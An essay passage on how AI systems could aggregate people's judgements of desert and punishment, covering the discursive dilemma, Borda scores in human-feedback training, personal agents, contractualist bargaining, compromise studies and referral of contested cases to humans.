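| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he intend it? | Does he deserve punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
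| Second respondent | Yes | No | No |
| Third respondent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority affirms both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars, including Kornhauser and Sager, found this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives no person special weight and treats every question in the same way.

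A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. It can vote on cause and intention and deduce from the results whether to punish, in which case the actor is punished, or vote only on punishment, in which case he goes free. It can also let one person decide. Discussion may bring people's views close enough together that the problem doesn't arise.

Another option is to require a larger majority. With three linked questions, the group endorses an answer only if more than two thirds of its members support it. Fewer than a third then reject each endorsed answer, so at least one person accepts all of them. Because that person's answers are consistent, the group's are too. However, this rule leaves some questions unanswered. In the example, no answer has more than two thirds of the votes, so the group would reach no view about the actor.

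The problem can be worse with more conditions. List and Pettit describe three employees who all oppose giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, although a majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so. The same can happen with judgements of desert. If punishment requires cause, intention and the lack of an excuse, each of three respondents might find a different condition unmet. All three would let the actor off, but a machine that combined the majority's answers on each condition would punish him. Designers who train a separate model for each part of a judgement should therefore also check the final verdict against people's own verdicts.

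### Majorities and averages

*Justice After Identity* (2026) lists several options for whose judgement a model should represent, including average opinion, experts, democratic consensus and the most vulnerable. Following the majority on a yes-or-no question gives as many people as possible the answer they would have given. But it treats a 51% majority like a 99% one, and the same minority can be outvoted every time.

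Current models are already nearly unanimous on some questions that divide people. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared people's choices with those of frontier models in ten scenarios that set one value against another. Among people who made the same choice when the order of the options was reversed, the majorities ranged from 52% to 74%. Where the models sided with the majority, they did so in 87% to 99% of trials. In three scenarios, most of the models' choices went against the human majority. Correcting those three would still leave the minority's view unrepresented, because a machine that followed the majority perfectly would choose the majority's option every time in all ten scenarios.

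Developers who train a language model on human feedback often use something closer to an average. Annotators choose the better of two replies, and a second model learns to score replies from these choices. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), under ideal conditions this method ranks replies by their Borda score. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

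Suppose a model can recommend jailing, fining or releasing an offender. Of 100 annotators, 65 rank jail first, then a fine, then release. The other 35 rank a fine first, then release, then jail.

| Recommendation | Preferred to jail | Preferred to a fine | Preferred to release | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | – | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Fine | 35% | – | 100% | 67.5% |
| Release | 35% | 0% | – | 17.5% |

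Training would favour the fine, although 65 people prefer jail. This is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks the fine last. Halpern and colleagues note the common complaint that the method rewards bland answers over ones that people strongly support or oppose. If the developers first replaced each split vote with the majority's choice, as many do, jail would win.

The Borda score also depends on which replies are in the data. If the model produces a second reply recommending the fine in slightly different words, and annotators are indifferent between the two, each scores (35 + 50 + 100)/3, or 61.7%. Jail still scores 65% and now comes first, though no annotator has changed their mind about the offender.

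### A model of each user

A developer could avoid combining people's judgements by giving each user an agent that judges as that user does. This preserves differences that a majority vote or an average would erase, and it suits private matters, such as whether a friend's favour deserves a present in return.

Reward and punishment usually affect someone other than the user. If a manager's agent copies her view that only long hours deserve a bonus, that view determines which of her employees get one. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that agents should be only "reasonably" steerable, and should not severely harm others or stop other people's agents from achieving their goals.

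Personal models may also misrepresent their users, particularly those whose preferences are unstable. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of how people choose between kidney patients, points out that these errors carry over when someone combines the models, so the result represents a population that doesn't exist.

### Rules people could agree to

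Contractualists ask what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues illustrate how this differs from maximising the total benefit. Two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would have no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution instead maximises the product of their gains. Each person gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second, for a product of 50.

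Real negotiations take time, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that AI systems approximate the agreement a negotiation would produce, using as little effort as the situation allows. An agent would follow an existing rule in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual or important ones. For new situations that affect many people, it might need to consult them. Suppose an agent deducts pay for lateness, and an employee arrives late because she stopped to help at a car crash. The agent could make an exception if it predicted that the employer and the other staff would all have accepted one.

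The researchers tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to reason from rules wrote little but often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right but wrote the most, and models told to choose between the two methods fell in between. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal, so the experiment shows that models can apply the method but doesn't test whether its answers are right.

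One objection is that bargaining favours the strong. Someone who will go hungry without a deal accepts less than someone who can walk away, and infants cannot bargain at all. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that people feel obligations to those with no bargaining power, and that their theory may not cover some of these obligations. They also ask who takes part in the bargain.

Punishment is harder to base on agreement, because an offender who has been caught has every reason to refuse it. People would have to agree on the rules before they knew whether they would be offenders or victims. They might choose whatever rules kept them safest, such as making owners pay for a dog's first bite, even if a careful owner didn't deserve to pay. A contractualist machine could therefore impose penalties that people would accept for reasons other than whether the offender deserves them.

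### Which compromises do people prefer?

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Jared Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer the option that gives the largest total when each group's benefits are added, or the largest product when they are multiplied. American adults chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger total (203 compared with 153), but the equal one has a much larger product (132,651 compared with 10,201).

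When the two methods disagreed, 54% of answers favoured the larger product and 17% the larger total. With charts, support for the product rose to between 67% and 76%. Support was high even when respondents saw only a chart designed to make the totals easy to compare. The product also did better than a rule that helps the worst-off group most.

Without charts, many respondents seem to have struggled with the numbers. Even when both methods recommended the same proposal, only 42% of answers chose it. Also, no group in the scenarios had done anything to earn a larger share, and people might accept a less equal split if one group had worked harder for it. Using these results to choose a method would also mean relying on a majority again, this time to decide how to compromise.

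### Judgements revised on reflection

In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) argue for starting from popular judgement without simply copying it. They propose that researchers collect moral intuitions, by which they mean quick judgements that people hold with confidence, then reduce the biases in these intuitions and look for reasons that support them. They reject leaving values to a committee of experts, which could overlook the variety of views in society and lose the public's trust. They also reject adopting whatever most people prefer, which could exploit minorities.

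One objection to following popular judgements is that they carry prejudice. If respondents punish one ethnic group more harshly than another for the same offence, a larger survey only measures the prejudice more precisely. Cecchini and colleagues call this problem "garbage in, garbage out" and reply that experiments can improve the judgements a machine is given. For instance, telling respondents how else events could have turned out reduces hindsight bias, and showing them admired members of a group can weaken prejudice against it, at least for a time.

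This reply is convincing for errors that people would admit to, but researchers must still decide what counts as an error. Many people think a driver who kills someone deserves more punishment than an equally reckless driver who doesn't, even after comparing the two. A researcher who treated the effect of the outcome as a bias and removed it would be overruling them. Cecchini and colleagues accept that their method has to assume some values, such as human dignity.

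Savulescu and colleagues propose a related method, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which would screen public attitudes for prejudice and then look for policies that both the public and the major ethical theories support. This gives a judgement more support than popularity alone, but there may be no policy that both support. Cecchini and colleagues expect some conflicts to remain even when both sides are unbiased and have good reasons, and would leave those to politics.

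### Leaving contested cases to people

A machine could act on its own where people agree and refer the rest to a person. This fits what people seem willing to accept. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found in an experiment with 302 participants that people were more open to an AI that checks whether others comply with moral standards than to one that makes moral decisions. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation. When explaining their answers, 35% of those asked about checking mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about deciding.

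The machine first has to recognise which cases are contested, and language models are poor at reproducing how divided people are. Surveys could help identify these cases. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* found the scenarios in which people were most torn by measuring how many switched answers when the options changed order, and those people also took longer to decide. But people who firmly disagree with each other would not switch, so a designer would also need to measure disagreement between people.

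Referring a case to a person also doesn't settle whose judgement should prevail. With a single reviewer, the outcome again depends partly on how harsh or lenient that person is. One alternative, proposed in the kidney study, is a citizens' assembly, in which a selected group discusses a question and tries to agree on a policy. An assembly can hear from people who would be outvoted in a survey, but discussion made mock juries' awards less predictable, so it may be safer for assemblies to set general rules than to decide individual penalties.

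Someone also has to decide what the agent does while a case awaits review. If it withholds a disputed bonus until a committee meets, the employee goes without the money. If it pays at once, the company may struggle to get the money back. Designers could choose the option whose mistakes are easier to undo, though the employee and the company may disagree about which that is.
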